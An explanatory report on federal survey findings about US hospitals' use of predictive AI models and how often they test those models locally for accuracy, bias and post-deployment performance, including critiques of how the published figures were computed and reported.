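# US hospitals' use and evaluation of predictive AI: the federal survey findings

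## Where do the figures come from, and what exactly were hospitals asked?

US health officials use the term "predictive AI" for models that classify patients or events or give them a risk score. Some of these models use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records. Others are ordinary statistical formulas, some of them decades old. Hospitals use them to estimate which inpatients are about to deteriorate, which patients are likely to be readmitted and who will miss an appointment. The main national figures on how many hospitals use these models, and how many have tested them on their own patients, come from one questionnaire. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, sends it out each year with federal funding. Most of the literature calls it the AHA IT Supplement, though the AHA titled its 2026 edition the IT Survey.

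A typical example of predictive AI is a sepsis score, which estimates the chance that a patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. Sepsis is an uncontrolled reaction to infection that can kill quickly. A model calculates the score from the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results in the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the software in which staff keep and use patient data. The score appears on the patient's chart, and a nurse gets an alert if it is above a set threshold. A model is EHR-integrated if its output appears in the EHR or in an app that opens from the EHR.

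The hospital may have got the score from its EHR vendor, bought it from another company (a third party), or built it in-house or within its health system (a self-developed model). In each case, the developers may have fitted the score to patients quite unlike the hospital's current ones. This is a reason for local evaluation, which means testing a model on data from the hospital or health system that uses it. For the sepsis score, an accuracy evaluation might measure sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis who trigger the alert) and specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who don't). A bias evaluation checks whether the errors fall unequally on groups of patients. If 10% of white patients without sepsis set off the alert and 20% of Black patients without sepsis do, Black patients without sepsis have false alarms at twice the rate, which an overall accuracy figure would not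 show. Post-implementation monitoring means evaluating the score after it has gone into use, because patients, equipment and record-keeping habits change.

The federal money comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a division of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that works on health IT policy, standards and certification. In 2024 HHS renamed the office ASTP/ONC, where ASTP stands for Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy. In March 2026 HHS reversed that reorganization and restored the old name (HHS, 2026). Documents from between those dates often have only "ASTP" on the cover, but they come from the same office.

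ONC has worked with the AHA since 2008, originally to find out how many hospitals had an EHR and whether they could exchange records. Nearly every hospital now has an EHR, so ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* is the office's last formal report on EHR adoption. The AHA first asked hospitals about predictive AI in 2023, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Those questions now appear every year, while other topics rotate in and out.

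Four analyses of the AI answers matter here. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues reported the 2023 answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). ONC's Data Brief 80, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), compared 2023 with 2024. The other two are mainly about generative AI, which produces new text, but also cover predictive AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used those from 2025.

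| Analysis | Where and when it appeared | Survey year | Hospitals analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | Health Affairs, January 2025 | 2023 | 2,425 |
| Chang and colleagues (Data Brief 80) | ONC, September 2025 | 2023 and 2024 | 2,425 and 2,080 |
| Everson and colleagues | JAMA Network Open, December 2025 | 2024 | 2,174 |
| Richwine and colleagues | Health Affairs Scholar, October 2026 | 2025 | 2,203 |

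ONC staff co-wrote all four, and Jordan Everson is an author on each. When two of them agree about the same year, the agreement only checks the arithmetic, because both use the same survey answers. ONC does not appear to have issued its own brief on the 2025 AI answers. Its February 2026 hospital brief, *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing*, covers a different subject.

### From questionnaire to percentage

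The survey goes to the chief executive of every US hospital, including those outside the American Hospital Association (AHA), with a request that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT fill it in, typically the chief information officer (CIO). Respondents answer by mail or on a secure website, and hospitals that don't respond get further letters and phone calls. The last question in the AHA's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) is whether the CIO has reviewed the answers if someone else filled in the form. Respondents are asked to describe their hospital as of the day they finish the form, so each hospital's "2025" answers describe a day between April and October of that year.

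All four analyses cover only non-federal acute care hospitals, which excludes Veterans Affairs hospitals. The group consists of general medical and surgical, children's general, and cancer hospitals in the 50 states and the District of Columbia that are owned privately or by state or local governments. Responses came from 2,547 of these hospitals in 2023 (58%), 2,253 in 2024 (51%) and 2,351 in 2025 (55%). The percentages are shares of all non-federal acute care hospitals (4,376 in 2024), not of all hospitals that received the form, which the AHA sent to 6,175 hospitals of all types in 2025.

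The published tables leave out some responses. Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that skipped the question on use or answered "don't know", which reduced their sample from 2,547 to 2,425 for 2023 and from 2,253 to 2,080 for 2024. The Association of Health Care Journalists mistakenly attributed the 2023 drop to the removal of federal hospitals, but both counts cover only non-federal ones. Everson and colleagues kept hospitals that did not know whether they used generative AI, and analyzed 2,174 hospitals from the same 2024 survey. Richwine and colleagues also kept hospitals that answered "don't know", counting them as not using AI, but dropped those with incomplete background data.

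Close to half of hospitals don't answer the IT questions, and they differ systematically from those that do. The analysts correct for this with inverse-probability weighting. Using data from the AHA's main Annual Survey, which researchers treat as a census of hospitals, they fit a logistic regression to estimate each hospital's probability of answering the IT questions. The estimate is based on the hospital's size, ownership, teaching status, system membership, region, urban or rural location, and whether it has a cardiac intensive care unit. Each responding hospital then gets a weight equal to one divided by its estimated probability.

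Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 large hospitals and 40 of 100 small ones answer the survey. Each large respondent gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each small respondent gets 1/0.4 = 2.5. Each small respondent counts twice as much because small hospitals answered half as often. If 60 of the large respondents and 10 of the small ones use a predictive model, the raw share is 70 out of 120, or 58%. The weighted share is (60 × 1.25 + 10 × 2.5) / 200 = 100/200, or 50%.

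The correction is similar in size in the real data. In 2023, 1,696 of the 2,425 hospitals (70%) reported an EHR-integrated model. The national estimate from Nong and colleagues was 65%, as McDill (2025) reported for their university in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Independent hospitals, those outside any health system, explain part of such gaps. They made up 23% of the hospitals that Everson and colleagues analyzed and 31% after weighting.

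Weighting can still leave an estimate wrong, because it assumes that nonrespondents resemble respondents with the same listed characteristics. In the invented example, a quarter of the small respondents use a model. If only 6 of the 60 small nonrespondents do, the true national share is about 46%, but the weighted estimate is still 50%. Hospitals with no AI may well be less willing to fill out a form with a long AI section. The listed characteristics also omit a hospital's EHR vendor and operating margin, both of which Richwine and colleagues found to be associated with AI use. The vendor that matters most is Epic, the market leader. Vendor may be missing from the list partly because hospitals report it on the IT form itself, so the form can't supply it for hospitals that don't return it.

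### The wording of the questions

In 2023 and 2024 the AHA asked hospitals whether they used any "machine learning or other predictive models" with output or recommendations "in your EHR or an App embedded in or launched by your EHR". Its example of a model without machine learning was APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care patients, so a hospital with only that score in its EHR counts as a user of predictive AI.

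The answer format changed between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 respondents chose from one list: machine learning, other predictive models, neither, or don't know. Those who chose "neither" or "don't know" skipped the follow-up questions and went to question 29. In 2024 machine learning and other predictive models each had a separate line, with yes, no or don't know as the answers. Respondents who have to answer yes or no about other predictive models may remember one they would have overlooked in a list, so part of any rise from 2023 to 2024 could come from the new format. Chang and colleagues print both versions but don't estimate the effect of the change. The 2024 data also include hospitals that named a purpose for which they used predictive models but did not report a model integrated with their EHR. Everson and colleagues put these hospitals in a separate category.

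The American Hospital Association made a larger change in 2025, when it asked separately about AI integrated into the EHR and AI that was not. Hospitals that answered no to either question now also indicated whether they planned to start within a year. Richwine and colleagues counted a yes to either question as use, so their overall figure for predictive AI includes models that the main 2023 and 2024 figures exclude. A comparison with those years has to use their figure for EHR-integrated predictive AI, and even then the question format differs.

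The question about who developed a hospital's models, "Who developed the machine learning or other predictive models used at your hospital?", stayed much the same from 2023 to 2025. Respondents could select all that applied: EHR developer, third-party developer, self-developed, public domain and don't know. Most hospitals have more than one model, so the shares add up to well over 100%.

On evaluation, the AHA asked what share of the hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Respondents answered separately for these lines:

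- model accuracy, with sensitivity and specificity as examples;
- model bias, with the example of "false positive parity" across patients of different races or conditions;
- post-implementation evaluation or monitoring, which Chang and colleagues say was not on the 2023 form, although the table of questions in their own appendix does not mark it as new.

The possible answers were "all models", "most models", "some models", "few models", "none" and "don't know". The form doesn't define "most" or "few". A hospital that has tested its only model answers "all", and so does one that has tested all forty of its models. Because the question includes the words "or health system", a small hospital can truthfully answer "all models" if its parent system ran the tests at a distant big city hospital. There is also no question about what the tests found, how many patients they covered or whether anyone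 switched a model off afterwards.

The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals that use AI to predict inpatient risks whether they routinely use an early-detection algorithm for sepsis, excluding pilots. Sepsis was previously only an example within a broader answer. But the 2026 form no longer has the general question about who developed the models. Hospitals instead report the source for each use as either the EHR developer or "any other source", so bought third-party models will be indistinguishable from self-developed ones.

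### Limits that apply to every figure

All the answers are self-reported, and the form does not ask for test results or supporting documents. The respondent is usually an IT executive, who may know little about what the radiology department or the corporate data science team has checked. In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive models answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy testing, and an unknown number of others may have guessed.

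Every percentage is a share of hospitals, not of patients whose care involves a model or of models that somebody has tested. The difference is large because US hospitals vary so much in size, and a 25-bed hospital counts as much in the national percentage as a 900-bed teaching hospital. In Everson and colleagues' weighted 2024 figures, half of hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and 12% have 400 or more. About 30% are critical access hospitals, a special Medicare status held by hospitals that have 25 beds or fewer and are usually remote.

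The hospitals are also not independent observations. Around 70% belong to a health system, and hospitals in one system often share an EHR, an IT department and a policy on AI. A single office may answer for dozens of hospitals, so one decision at headquarters can change dozens of answers at once. Chang and colleagues attribute some of the large swings between 2023 and 2024 partly to this kind of system-wide adoption. Answers from two thousand hospitals therefore reflect far fewer than two thousand separate decisions about AI. The problem is worst in small subgroups, such as the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 data, where a few large chains could determine the result.

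## How many hospitals use predictive AI, for what, and who builds it?

ONC's Data Brief 80 reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The rise is statistically significant, but both figures exclude hospitals that skipped the question or answered "don't know". Counting those hospitals as non-users would give roughly 63% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, a rise of about three points instead of five.

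Two other figures for 2023 have been published. Nong and colleagues reported 65% from the same survey answers, so the one-point difference must come from the weights or from rounding. Chen and Yan (2025) reported 73% in *Hospital Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Adoption by Neighborhood Deprivation*. They looked only at general medical and surgical hospitals, and their figure matches the unweighted count (1,670 of 2,285). All three figures could be somewhat high. According to MedTech Dive, Nong and colleagues cautioned that excitement about AI might have led hospitals to overstate their use of it.

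### Which hospitals use it

The national average hides very large differences between types of hospital. The table gives ONC's figures for EHR-integrated predictive AI.

| Hospitals compared | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System-affiliated / independent | 81% / 31% | 86% / 37% |
| Market-leading EHR vendor / all other vendors | 87% / 48% | 90% / 50% |
| Large (400 beds or more) / small (under 100) | 90% / 53% | 96% / 59% |
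| Other hospitals / critical access hospitals | 74% / 46% | 80% / 50% |
| Urban / rural | 77% / 48% | 81% / 56% |

Use of predictive AI rose in every group of hospitals, but most of the gaps between groups barely changed. The gap between system-affiliated and independent hospitals went from 50 percentage points to 49. Only the urban-rural gap narrowed noticeably, from 29 points to 25.

These gaps overlap, because a rural hospital is often also small, independent and without Epic. Richwine and colleagues separated the factors with a regression on the 2025 answers, which compares hospitals that are alike in the other listed respects. System members were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI, and Epic customers 21 points more likely than other vendors' customers. Large hospitals led small ones by 14 points, and hospitals in the top fifth for operating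 margin led the rest by 13. Critical access hospitals were 8 points behind. Urban location made no difference at all, so rural hospitals seem to lag because of their size, independence, finances and software, and not because they are rural. (The regression counts models outside the EHR as well, so its results don't translate exactly into the gaps in the table.)

Epic supplies its customers with ready-made models, but hospitals that can afford Epic may also have more staff and money for AI. The regression only partly controls for those differences, so the 21 points are not a reliable estimate of the effect of installing Epic.

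Nong and colleagues also found less use among hospitals in areas that score high on the Social Deprivation Index, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported. They inferred that hospitals with marginalized patients might miss out on benefits of AI. Chen and Yan estimated the difference using the same 2023 survey and another index, the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 indicators of education, employment, housing quality and poverty. They averaged the index over the area each hospital serves and sorted hospitals into quarters. Hospitals in the most deprived quarter were 10 percentage points less likely to use predictive models than those in the least deprived quarter, and hospitals in the second most deprived quarter were 9 points less likely. Chen and Yan compared hospitals within the same state and adjusted for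 size, ownership, teaching status and rural location.

Their analysis did not account for system membership or EHR vendor, the two strongest predictors in the 2025 data, so these may explain some of the 10-point difference. Richwine and colleagues accounted for both and still found a 6-point difference for the most deprived fifth of areas, though they used the Social Deprivation Index and a broader definition of use.

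Chen and Yan found that hospitals in more deprived areas were less likely to have predictive models, but among hospitals that had them, the number of uses did not differ by deprivation. They also found that hospitals in accountable care organizations, groups of providers that share responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care, were 15 percentage points more likely to use models. They suggested from this that joining such a group would raise adoption in deprived areas. A one-time survey can't establish that, since better-organized hospitals may be more likely both to join these groups and to use models.

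### What hospitals use it for

ONC reported uses as shares of hospitals that have predictive AI, and Richwine and colleagues as shares of all hospitals. The third column of figures below multiplies ONC's 2024 shares by 71%, which converts them to shares of all hospitals.

| Use | 2023, share of users | 2024, share of users | 2024, share of all hospitals (approximate) | 2025, share of all hospitals |
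|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 92% | 92% | 65% | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% | 62% | 59% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% | 48% | 53% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% | 43% | 53% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% | 32% | 41% |
| Monitoring health | 34% | 33% | 23% | 39% |
| Interpreting medical images | not asked | not asked | – | 55% |

Almost every hospital with predictive AI uses it to identify inpatients at risk, for example of sepsis or a fall. That was already true in 2023, so the growth since then has come from other uses, mainly administrative ones. Among these hospitals, the share using it for billing rose by 25 percentage points in one year, and the share using it for scheduling rose by 16. The share using it to identify high-risk outpatients, such as those likely to be readmitted, rose by 9.

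The billing figure is the hardest to interpret. In 2023 and 2024, the option on the form was "simplify or automate billing procedures", so some respondents may have ticked it for ordinary automation that involves no prediction. In 2025, the American Hospital Association added an example, "propensity to pay", which means an estimate of whether a patient will pay the bill.

Scheduling models can affect care too. The Association of Health Care Journalists described a case at the University of California, San Francisco, where clinicians examined a scheduling tool in their EHR. The tool predicted missed appointments from factors including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and it double-booked the slots of likely no-shows. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided to stop double-booking likely no-shows and instead offer them flexible times,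 telehealth visits and help with transportation or childcare.

Fewer than half of the hospitals using predictive AI applied it to treatment recommendations or to monitoring health, for example through wearable devices. ONC speculated that the risk of errors might be holding hospitals back, citing a university web page about AI in medical billing and coding. The 2025 figures for both uses are much higher, but that year's survey also asked explicitly about AI outside the EHR, where data from wearables may well be kept.

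### Who builds the models

Most hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their EHR vendor. According to ONC, 79% did in 2023 and 80% did in 2024. The share of these hospitals using third-party models fell from 59% to 52% over the same period, and the share using self-developed models fell from 54% to 50%.

The 2023 shares add up to 192% because respondents could select every source that applied. Fierce Healthcare reported that 26% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from all three sources and 24% had only their EHR vendor's. If every hospital with predictive AI had models from at least one of the three, about 40% had models from exactly two, so around two-thirds combined models from different kinds of developers.

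ONC saw signs of "an active and competitive market" for administrative tools, in which hospitals don't depend on their EHR vendor. Its main evidence is that the use of predictive AI for billing grew faster among hospitals with no models from their EHR vendor. These hospitals make up a fifth of predictive AI users, and the share using it for billing rose 60 points in one year, from 13% to 73%. Among users with at least one model from their EHR vendor, the share rose 15 points, to 58%.

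The comparison is weaker than it looks because the AHA asked about uses and developers in separate questions. The 2023 and 2024 answers therefore don't show who built a hospital's billing model. A hospital with Epic's sepsis score and a third party's billing tool counts as a hospital with EHR vendor models. Scheduling, the other administrative use, grew by 19 points among hospitals with EHR vendor models and by 6 among the rest, the opposite of the pattern for billing. The shares of hospitals using models from third parties and in-house teams also fell while the EHR vendors' share held steady, which one would not expect if hospitals were generally turning to those developers.

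ONC cautioned that decisions by whole health systems caused some of the large changes. The clearest example is for-profit hospitals with predictive AI, where the share with self-developed models fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. It's unlikely that so many hospitals separately abandoned their own models within a year. A large chain may have replaced its models at all its hospitals, or someone at its headquarters may have started classifying the same models differently. A change in which hospitals answered the survey could also have contributed. The survey answers aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

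For-profit hospitals make up only about 14% of all hospitals, but they have a large influence on the national trends. In 2024, 69% of them used predictive AI, and three-quarters of those users, or about 7% of all hospitals, had no model from their EHR vendor. Across all ownership types, hospitals using predictive AI without a vendor model were also about 14% of all hospitals (a fifth of the 71% using predictive AI). Roughly half of the group that accounts for the 60-point jump in billing was for-profit, so a few chains adopting a billing tool could have produced much of the jump.

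For-profit hospitals also account for the national decline in self-developed models, from 54% to 50% of users. They made up about one in eight users, and their share with self-developed models fell by 40 points, enough to lower the national figure by about 5 points. The share rose from 53% to 54% among nonprofit users and from 26% to 35% among government-owned ones. The decline in third-party models was broader, and among nonprofit users the share fell from 59% to 50%.

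The 2025 survey offers better evidence on competition, because the AHA asked for the source of each use. Of the hospitals that used AI to help interpret medical images, 73% got it only from sources other than their EHR vendor. Of those that used it for clinical decision support, 41% had tools from both their EHR vendor and another source. Hospitals can buy elsewhere, but much of this looks like a division of labor, with outside companies strongest where a tool needs little data from the EHR, as Richwine and colleagues point out. The survey doesn't show that a third party can sell a hospital a sepsis score when its EHR vendor already offers one.

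### The 2025 survey and the apparent fall in use

In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to Richwine and colleagues. Many hospitals used both models integrated into their EHR and models outside it, and each type was used by 57% of hospitals. The 69% figure appears in the paper's tables and conclusion. The text of the results section gives 66% for predictive AI overall, but that is the share of hospitals using both predictive and generative AI.

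In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which overtook predictive AI for the first time. Its most common use was ambient documentation, in which software drafts a clinical note from a recording of the visit (73% of hospitals). Use of generative AI integrated with the EHR nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues report that generative AI use more than doubled, but they compare the overall 2025 figure of 77% with the 2024 figure for EHR-integrated tools only.

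Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR vendor, 68% from third parties and 55% from their own staff or health system. The best comparison for 2024 comes from Everson and colleagues, who also included hospitals whose predictive AI was not integrated with their EHR and found 78%, 51% and 48%, respectively. The 17-point rise for third parties may be partly due to the new survey form, which added medical imaging to the list of uses and mentioned AI outside the EHR. Respondents who had just read about these were more likely to remember the radiology department's software.

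The new form also makes it harder to compare overall use between years. The drop from ONC's 71% for 2024 to 57% for 2025 almost certainly doesn't mean that a fifth of the hospitals with EHR-integrated predictive AI gave it up within a year.

Part of the 14-point difference arises because ONC left "don't know" answers out of the denominator, while the two later analyses kept them in. The 2024 analysis by Everson and colleagues is therefore a fairer starting point. It found that 52.3% of hospitals had machine learning integrated with the EHR and a further 16.2% had only other kinds of integrated predictive models. Using the combined figure of 68.5% reduces the difference by about 2.5 points.

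The remaining 11.5 points coincide with the AHA's switch to separate questions about integrated and non-integrated AI. The new questions no longer mentioned apps opened from the EHR, so a sepsis score in such an app clearly counted as a yes in 2024 but could be reported as either integrated or non-integrated in 2025. Some hospitals that were still rolling out a model, and would previously have said yes, may also have chosen the new answer "No but plan to use in the next year".

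Total use changed less than integrated use, as expected if respondents moved models from one heading to the other. Total use was 76.3% in 2024, including the 7.8% of hospitals that used predictive AI without reporting EHR integration, and 69% in 2025, which still leaves a gap of about 7 points.

Even this comparison uses a stricter definition of a user for 2025. The 7.8% are hospitals that only named a purpose for their models, whereas Richwine and colleagues required a yes to one of the questions about types of AI. In 2025, 1,712 hospitals ticked at least one predictive use, but only 1,605 count as users. Some of the others had probably answered "don't know" about the type of AI, since the AHA told respondents to skip the list of uses only if they had answered no for every type. If the additional hospitals have average weights, counting all 1,712 would raise the 2025 total to about 74% and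 shrink the gap to 2 or 3 points. That may overcorrect, because hospitals with only generative AI also saw the list and could have ticked a predictive use such as image interpretation.

Total use was therefore between 2 and 7 points lower in 2025 than in 2024, and the published figures don't explain why. The gap could come from different hospitals answering the survey or from a small real decline. A real drop of 11.5 points in integrated use is much less plausible, because it would mean that about 500 hospitals had switched off their integrated models in a year when the share of all hospitals predicting inpatient risks rose from about 65% to 70%. But nobody asked the same hospitals both versions of the question, so how much of the 11.5 points comes from the wording can only be inferred.

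## How many hospitals test their models for accuracy and bias?

Two analyses of the same survey answers from the same 1,696 hospitals produced figures for 2023 that appear to contradict each other. Nong and colleagues reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. ONC's Data Brief 80 gave 80% and 73%.

ONC's headline figures include every hospital that had tested any of its models, even "few" of them, while Nong and colleagues included only hospitals that had tested most or all. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, also describe Nong's figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, as the share of hospitals testing most or all of their models. ONC's own breakdown supports this, with 63% of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

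Both figures also cover the same group of hospitals. The study's abstract, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), gives the 61% as a share of "hospitals that used models", not of all hospitals. Blank answers could explain the remaining two-point difference on accuracy. ONC excluded them from its denominator. If Nong and colleagues included them, blanks from about 2% of hospitals would be enough to produce the difference, given rounding.

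| Local evaluation, share of hospitals with predictive AI | All or most models | Some or few models | None or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Post-implementation monitoring, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 21% |

Most news coverage of the study left out the cut-off, and the study's own wording made that easy. MedTech Dive quoted its statement that 56% of these hospitals "did not report evaluating their deployed models for bias", although about half of that 56% had tested some or a few of their models. Only 27% reported no bias testing at all. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025), Nong called what the 44% do "robust evaluation". That description is closer to what the survey found, but the survey measures how many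 models a hospital has tested, not how well it tested them.

### What changed in 2024

The share of hospitals testing at least one model rose only slightly between 2023 and 2024, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The share testing all or most of their models rose much more, by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias, and both increases are statistically significant. The share testing "some or few" fell by nearly as much, so the growth seems to have come from hospitals that already did some testing and extended it to more models. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored at least one model after it went into use, but there is no earlier figure for comparison.

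Richwine and colleagues published no evaluation figures from the 2025 survey, so these are the latest.

Few hospitals say that they test none of their models. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. Subtracting those answers from the last column of the table leaves about 3%, 5% and 3% that answered "none".

Respondents who answered "don't know" may have been unaware of tests their hospital had run, or they may have been reluctant to write "none" when it hadn't run any. If everyone else answered correctly, the true share of hospitals that had tested at least one model for bias is between 74% and 95%, and the share that had tested all or most of their models is between 57% and 78%.

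Even the favorable reading is a little worrying, because if the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT can't say whether anyone has checked the models for bias, the nurses and doctors who act on the scores probably can't either.

### As a share of all hospitals

All these percentages leave out hospitals without predictive AI. Multiplying them by the adoption rate gives a rough figure for hospitals as a whole:

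- 2023: 66% × 44% = about 29% of hospitals used predictive AI and had tested all or most of their models for bias.
- 2024: 71% × 57% = about 40%.

Another 37% of hospitals in 2023, and 31% in 2024, used predictive AI without reporting that much bias testing. (With the lower adoption rates that count "don't know" as non-use, the two results are about 28% and 38%.)

By the same calculation, about 11% of independent hospitals (37% × 31%) and 53% of system-affiliated ones (86% × 62%) had predictive AI and tested most of it for bias in 2024. The difference is nearly fivefold because independent hospitals were less than half as likely to have predictive AI, and those that had it were half as likely to test most of it for bias.

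About 26% of independent hospitals use predictive AI without having reported bias tests on most of it, compared with 33% of system-affiliated hospitals. The share is lower at independent hospitals because most of them have no predictive AI. The host of Tradeoffs asked Nong whether not having it might be good for their patients. She said it could be if the models are bad, but that these hospitals face a choice between two bad options, using tools they can't validate or going without tools that might help.

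### Which hospitals test more

Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common among hospitals that developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system, as Fierce Healthcare reported. ONC's breakdown covers other characteristics and both years. It compares percentages for one characteristic at a time, without adjusting for the others. ONC doesn't state what share of its models a hospital had to evaluate to be counted, but the average across ownership groups, weighted by size, is 57% for bias in 2024, so the figures must count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

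| Hospitals with predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-affiliated | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Market-leading EHR vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| All other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% | 65% |
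| Medium (100–399 beds) | 64% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Nonprofit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% | 48% |

The gaps in adoption hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but some of the gaps in testing grew a lot. System-affiliated hospitals led independent ones in testing for bias by 16 percentage points in 2023 and by 31 in 2024. The lead of Epic's customers over other vendors' customers grew from 3 points to 19. System-affiliated hospitals make up more than 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI, so the 16-point rise in their rate of bias testing accounts for essentially the whole national increase. The rate among independent hospitals stayed about the same, but the sample included fewer than 200 that use predictive AI, so a modest change in either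 direction could have gone undetected.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of the vendor from that of the health system, because Epic's customers are more often large and part of a system, and a system's tests count for all its hospitals. The table would look the same whether Epic's software or services made testing easier in 2024 or the systems that use Epic tightened their policies that year.

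For-profit hospitals reported by far the most testing in both years, with the same percentage for bias as for accuracy. At other hospitals, bias testing was much less common than accuracy testing. The for-profit figures probably reflect the answers of a few large chains. Without for-profit hospitals, the national figure for bias testing in 2023 would have been about 38% instead of 44%.

Nong and colleagues suggested that building and testing models take similar technical skills, which is plausible. But when the share of for-profit users with self-developed models fell by 40 points in 2024, the share testing most of their models for bias barely changed. Testing in this group therefore did not depend on building models in-house, unless the chains had merely relabeled the models they already had.

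Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were more likely to report local evaluation than hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. The AHA asked one set of evaluation questions about all of a hospital's predictive models together, so a hospital that answered "most models" may have left out its billing model or its sepsis score. The survey therefore can't confirm the Association of Health Care Journalists' interpretation that hospitals test their billing and outpatient models less, though that may well be true.

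### Testing and the move to generative AI

Everson and colleagues counted how many of three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and post-implementation monitoring) each hospital had done on most or all of its predictive models. Of the 1,752 hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 46.7% had done all three, 11.0% two, 9.7% one and 32.6% none.

The last figure includes hospitals that had tested some or a few of their models and hospitals that answered "don't know", although Everson and colleagues write that almost a third of hospitals indicated that they followed none of these practices. Their rates for the separate evaluations, 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring, are lower than ONC's. One reason may be that about a tenth of their sample had only models outside the EHR, which ONC excluded. They also appear to have counted blank answers as no testing.

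Hospitals cluster at the two extremes, doing either all three kinds of evaluation or none. If the three were unrelated, those rates would imply that only about 18% of hospitals do all three and 8% do none. Hospitals with a formal review process may run every check together, or some respondents may have given the same answer on all three lines of the form.

Everson and colleagues counted each hospital's evaluations to find out whether the hospitals quickest to adopt generative AI were also those that tested their existing models. They compared "early adopters", which already used generative AI in their EHR in 2024, with "fast followers", which planned to start within a year. Compared with hospitals that did only one evaluation, those that did all three were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be early adopters rather than fast followers (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6).

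That figure is adjusted for size, ownership, EHR vendor, finances and the hospital's use of predictive AI. The raw gap is much larger. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or about to, 50% of those with all three evaluations were already using it, compared with 78% of those with one. More than half of the raw gap reflects other differences between the hospitals. For-profit ownership may explain part of this, since for-profit hospitals reported the most testing, and only 6.5% of them already used generative AI while 51.4% planned to.

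Everson and colleagues infer that some of the fast followers are cautious hospitals that test all their models and want more evidence before buying. They also suggest that a hospital's EHR vendor and finances influence adoption more than its ability to evaluate what it adopts. They worry that some hospitals are adopting generative AI without complete safeguards.

The evidence that testing made hospitals more cautious about generative AI is thin, though. Hospitals with one evaluation were 23.3 points more likely than those with none to be using generative AI or planning to within a year, so testing did not simply slow adoption. The 12.1-point difference is relative to hospitals with exactly one evaluation, which make up less than a tenth of users, or about 170 hospitals. The abstract also goes further than the data when it states that hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to be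 planning generative AI than using it. Among hospitals that did all three evaluations, the two shares were equal, at 40.2% each.

Many fast followers were probably only about a year behind the early adopters. Richwine and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals were using EHR-integrated generative AI in 2025, more than the 56% that had been using it or planning to in 2024. The evaluation questions covered only predictive models, so the results don't show whether either group tested its generative tools.

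### Who is accountable for testing

In 2024 the AHA asked for the first time who is accountable for evaluating models, and respondents could choose several answers. Among hospitals with predictive AI, ONC found:

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force specifically for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee or other general committee | 56% |
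| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Most hospitals (74%) named more than one of these parties, and 13% named all five. ONC compared this to the "three lines of defense" in finance, where the staff who use a model, a risk management team and internal auditors each check it. That system works only if the three have separate duties. The survey answers show how many parties a hospital listed, but five parties with overlapping duties may each assume that another has done the test.

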